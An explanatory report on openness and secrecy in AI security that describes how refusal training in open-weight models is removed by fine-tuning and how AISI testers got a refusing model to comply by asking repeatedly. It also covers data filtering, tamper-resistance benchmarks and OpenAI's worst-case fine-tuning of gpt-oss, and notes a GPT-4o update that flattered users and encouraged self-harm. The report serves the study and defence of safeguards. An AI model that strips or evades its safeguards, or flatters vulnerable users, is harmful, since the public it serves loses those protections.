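- Secrecy raises the cost of examining a system by the same amount for everyone, and nobody finds a closed system impossible to examine.
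- When a researcher finds a flaw first, the owner can fix it.

Interviews with researchers give some support to the first assumption, but no one has directly tested the conclusion. Park and Park note that nobody can easily find out what would have happened to a closed system if its owner had opened it.

The model assumes equal costs for researchers and criminals, but a developer could lower them for researchers alone. In the model, openness includes promising not to sue researchers and paying them for reports, as well as publishing documentation. A developer could therefore keep some details secret, which would keep costs high for criminals, while making research cheaper for people it trusts, for instance by giving outside testers confidential access. Park and Park did not analyse this case, but their reasoning suggests that it would be better than secrecy towards everyone.

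### Flaws that a developer can't readily fix

The assumption about fixing flaws is the most doubtful for AI. Park and Park leave out what happens after someone finds a flaw. We can extend their comparison by letting $u$ be the share of researchers' discoveries that criminals exploit anyway, because the developer has no adequate fix. If criminals are first with probability $b$ and researchers with probability $g$, the chance of an attack is

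$$b + ug$$

Suppose that in an open system, criminals find a flaw first 20% of the time and researchers 80%. In a closed system, suppose criminals find it first 50% of the time, researchers 45%, and nobody finds it the other 5%. If the developer fixes every flaw that researchers report, the chance of an attack is 20% for the open system and 50% for the closed one. If the developer can fix none of them and criminals exploit them all, the chances are 100% and 95%. With these invented numbers, the open system is safer unless criminals exploit more than about 86% of the flaws that researchers report.

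For the retailer, $u$ varies from flaw to flaw. The retailer can fix a bug in the software that suspends accounts, but a jailbreak that exploits something in the base model's weights may survive retraining. Even then, the retailer can often respond to a report in other ways, such as adding the attack to the input classifier's training data or removing the assistant's power to issue refunds. Researchers can also lower $u$ by reporting privately and delaying publication, which gives the developer time to prepare.

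Park and Park discuss the growing backlog of software flaws, which AI tools find faster than people can fix. They argue that researchers may then get less satisfaction from reporting flaws, which would only strengthen the result. They are right about who finds a flaw first. But their measure of security counts every discovery by a researcher as a success, and a discovery may not be one if the flaw stays unfixed.

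Hall and colleagues mention a proposal to compare AI with biosecurity, the prevention of the misuse of dangerous organisms, because flaws are hard to fix in both. No one can update the human body the way developers update an operating system, so publishing a new way to cause disease may help attackers long before it helps anyone else. The comparison fits a jailbreak that works on many models and has no known fix. It gives less reason to hide a safeguard's general design, which researchers need to know to look for flaws that the developer can fix.

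### Where AI differs from ordinary software

Hall and colleagues consider whether private data might also make openness harder for AI. Ordinary software is mostly separate from the private data it handles, so a bank can publish its program without publishing its customers' records. But a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so people who want to know why it is biased or what it has memorised may need to see those data. The retailer can't publish its transcripts without exposing its customers. Publishing the fine-tuned weights instead could also reveal some of what the customers said.

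A researcher who finds a flaw may also not know whom to tell. If the assistant repeats a customer's address from the transcripts, the retailer, the customer and the company that made the base model all have an interest, and those interests may conflict. The retailer might want to keep the matter quiet, while the customer would want to know at once.

Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools also prohibit or discourage the work needed to find vulnerabilities. In Park and Park's model, such terms raise the cost for researchers, while criminals will probably ignore them.

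Hall and colleagues also raise the problem of metrics. Developers train and judge models by numerical scores, and once people know that a score matters, they try to raise it instead of doing what it was meant to measure. Suppose the retailer chooses between suppliers by how many of 500 test questions their models answer correctly. A supplier who knows the questions can train its model on the answers. The retailer can publish what it tests and how it scores the answers but keep the questions secret, and replace them if they leak. New questions won't help if the scoring itself is bad, for instance if it favours long answers, because suppliers can exploit that without knowing the questions.

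Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful when its full details are public. Spam filters seem to be one, since they work less well once spammers know exactly how the filters score a message. Security researchers have dealt with this problem for as long as they have built filters, so AI developers may be able to learn more from their experience than Hall and colleagues suggest.

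### What the law lets developers withhold

Recent rules for the largest AI models require some openness but allow exceptions for security. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played.

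Developers may remove passages from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of removing it, and keep the full text for five years.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it disclose more to regulators than to the public. They document facts such as a model's architecture and training process for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build on the model, but don't have to publish this documentation. Those with the most capable models also give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these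 when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information. The AI Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of their training content.

Neither set of rules distinguishes replaceable secrets from secret designs. A developer could disclose that two classifiers and a random review protect its model, and withhold only the thresholds, test questions and classifier weights. Researchers could then look for flaws. But the developer could also argue that even revealing the random review would weaken its security, in which case researchers might not know what to examine.

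Outsiders can't easily judge whether a developer was justified in removing text they can't see. In Europe, the AI Office can compare the published summary with the fuller document it has received. California's SB 53 requires the developer to keep the full text but doesn't require routinely sending it to the state, so readers there usually have only the developer's explanation of what is missing.

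## Protection when the weights are public

The retailer's secrets don't protect the open-weight model its assistant is built on. Someone who wants help with malware can download that model and run it on his own machine. He won't get the retailer's transcripts or the assistant's power to issue refunds, but he gets all of the model's general abilities, along with its architecture and weights, and he can change the weights however he likes.

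### Which safeguards survive a download

| Safeguard on a hosted model | What happens when an attacker runs his own copy |
|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | They disappear, because he doesn't have to run them |
| Rate limits | They disappear, and only his hardware limits him |
| Account suspensions and reviews of activity | They disappear, because he has no account and nobody else sees his messages |
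| System prompt | He writes his own |
| Refusal training | It comes with the weights, but he can train it away |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | They remain until he fills them, through further training or in the prompt |

A developer can publish classifiers alongside the weights, which helps honest companies such as the retailer. But anyone who runs the model can easily switch the classifiers off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

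Refusal training is only slightly harder to remove. It makes a refusal the most likely reply to certain requests, and an attacker can reverse this by training the model further on examples in which it complies. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps (updates of the weights) have consistently been enough to undo the best safety training. People have published thousands of text models with the refusals trained out. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model. In tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking a few more times.

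Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that this is also true of newer safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning. A developer who wants protection to keep working after the weights are downloaded can try to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge or make the weights hard to retrain.

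### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some with a filter on the training text and some without. The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive subjects. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look, and they stay in the training data.
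2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be about the sensitive subjects, while keeping ordinary biology.

The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, but the filtering relied mostly on the blocklist. For the first 500 billion tokens, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document the blocklist caught, 8.4% of the total. Only one of their two filtering methods used the classifier, and only for the last 50 billion tokens. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on standard tests of general knowledge and common sense, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that losing so much text could have effects these tests don't detect.

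The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless subjects. The original questions were a poor measure, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the sensitive documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit breaking, a later stage of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing methods applied after the main training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but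 it didn't change the filtered models' score.

Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds, because the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, but argue that getting good training text is harder. They say the datasets and tests they took their documents from cost more than $200,000 to make. But nobody yet knows how good an attacker's text would have to be.

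Filtering fails when the attacker supplies the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped because it also interferes with a model's use of information in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

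An attacker can also connect a model to a search tool that finds such documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that he could use the tool himself, so the model would add little. This is convincing if he needs a fact stated in an abstract, but less so if he has found a hundred papers and lacks the training to combine them. Human experts search their own field better than novices, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

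Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. A technical fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that isn't trained on them is unlikely to produce it. Toxic language and a tendency to help with crimes don't depend on particular facts, and filtering to prevent them has given mixed results. Hacking knowledge is hard to filter because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

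OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model whose biology data the company had not reduced in this way. With refusals trained out of both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective, but the result is little evidence about removing a subject completely, because a fact that appears in twenty documents will almost certainly survive the loss of half of them.

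The evidence from *Deep Ignorance* is stronger, but it comes from small models that were never trained as chatbots. A larger model might need a stricter filter, because it can learn more from each document and may infer dangerous facts from harmless ones.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also simulate attacks during training. It fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack achieves less. In general terms, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

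$$L_{\text{use}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\right]$$

where $L_{\text{use}}$ is the loss on ordinary tasks, $a(\theta)$ the weights after a simulated attack $a$, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ a measure of how harmful the attacked model is. The number $\lambda$ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. The average covers only the attacks that the developer simulates, so an attacker who knows which ones these are can try something else.

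Papers that propose such defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. A 2025 survey by Casper and colleagues found that in tests by other researchers, the best defences lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. The longer-lasting defences tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model answered forbidden requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one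 attack. The table shows the two defended versions that did best, alongside the ordinary model.

| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Harmfulness after the worst attack | MMLU-Pro score before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breaking | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| TAR, which simulates attacks during training | 0.76 | 0.18 |

TAR made the model slightly harder to corrupt but much less useful. The model's score fell partly because it gave answers in the wrong format, but mostly because its answers were wrong.

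Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness under deliberate attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The defences CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet average harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or more. These harmfulness scores don't mean the damaged models were dangerous, because an answer can be full and convincing but incorrect.

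Hossain and colleagues got their best results against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and to training data with 2% harmful examples. With its settings tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but another model's harmfulness was still 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher with every setting they tried.

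A defence like Booster could therefore help the retailer, whose transcripts might contain a few abusive conversations that would accidentally weaken the model's refusals. It wouldn't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals. Larger models seem no safer, since Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 in a smaller trial.

*TamperBench* tested how well models keep refusing, not whether they lack dangerous knowledge, so its results can't be compared directly with those of *Deep Ignorance*. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) proposes a narrower protection than general refusal, meant to stop a released model from acquiring one chosen ability through later training while leaving it useful for everything else.

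### The developer as attacker

If the safeguards may not last, a developer needs to know before release how dangerous the model would be without them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain the model extensively but not build one like it from scratch.

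The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

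They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biology | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
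| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, an outside group | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not tested |

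According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Their summary that the fine-tuned model fell short of o3 fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's, where the two models performed about equally.

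This kind of test can underestimate the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple. An attacker could also add back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

Comparing each release with earlier ones can also hide a gradual rise in danger. If ten developers in turn publish models that each score two points above the last, each model adds little, but together they raise the best open score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging the total danger as well as the increase from each release.

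When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after release and made no special effort to bring out their full capabilities. Its tests show what an attacker can get with little work, a lower standard than OpenAI's.

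### What closed weights gain

A developer that keeps its weights closed retains every safeguard in the first table, as long as nobody steals the weights. But those safeguards protect the public from a particular ability only until another developer publishes a model that has it.

Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and the average gap on it was 8 points. The open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and by April the best closed models scored above 157. These scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159.

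Open models' average lag behind closed ones across many abilities may not apply to the dangerous abilities. AISI found in July 2026 that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks, but only one from almost seven months earlier on long attacks against simulated networks. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but was well behind the best closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

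Defenders can use the strongest closed models during this time to find and fix flaws in their software, before attackers have similarly strong models without safeguards. A few months would help less against biological threats, because vaccines and laboratory controls usually take longer to prepare than a software update.

The lag could also change suddenly. AISI saw unusually large jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its results don't predict whether open models will match them as quickly. Once an open model catches up, using it may be cheap. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

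The gain from secrecy therefore depends on how far the developer's model is ahead of existing open ones. If the leading developer published its weights, the lag would disappear at once. Publishing a model that is no better than existing open ones would give attackers little they don't already have.

### Fixes, and copies that nobody can recall

Open weights also have security benefits. A company can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to a provider, and the provider can't change or withdraw the model. Researchers can study the weights, and other developers can build on what they find. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can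 stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

One successful defence doesn't settle this dispute. The last section's case for openness assumed that developers fix the flaws researchers report, but with open weights a fix works only if the person running the model installs it. If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on the retailer's base model, the developer can publish an improved version, and the retailer has good reason to switch to it. But someone who misuses his own copy will keep the old version. In the formula $b + ug$, the share $u$ of researchers' discoveries that criminals can still exploit may therefore be small for attacks on the retailer, but it is close to 1 for misuse of a downloaded model.

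Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could take down only its own copy.

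Some developers may compromise, for example by publishing most of a model's layers and keeping the rest on their own servers. In small models, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, but nobody knows how much harder this would be in a large one.

A simpler precaution is to offer the model as a hosted service first. The developer can then watch for unexpected uses, retrain the model if necessary, and run its worst-case tests again before publishing the weights. This postpones the benefits of openness, but the developer can still decide not to publish if it finds a serious problem.
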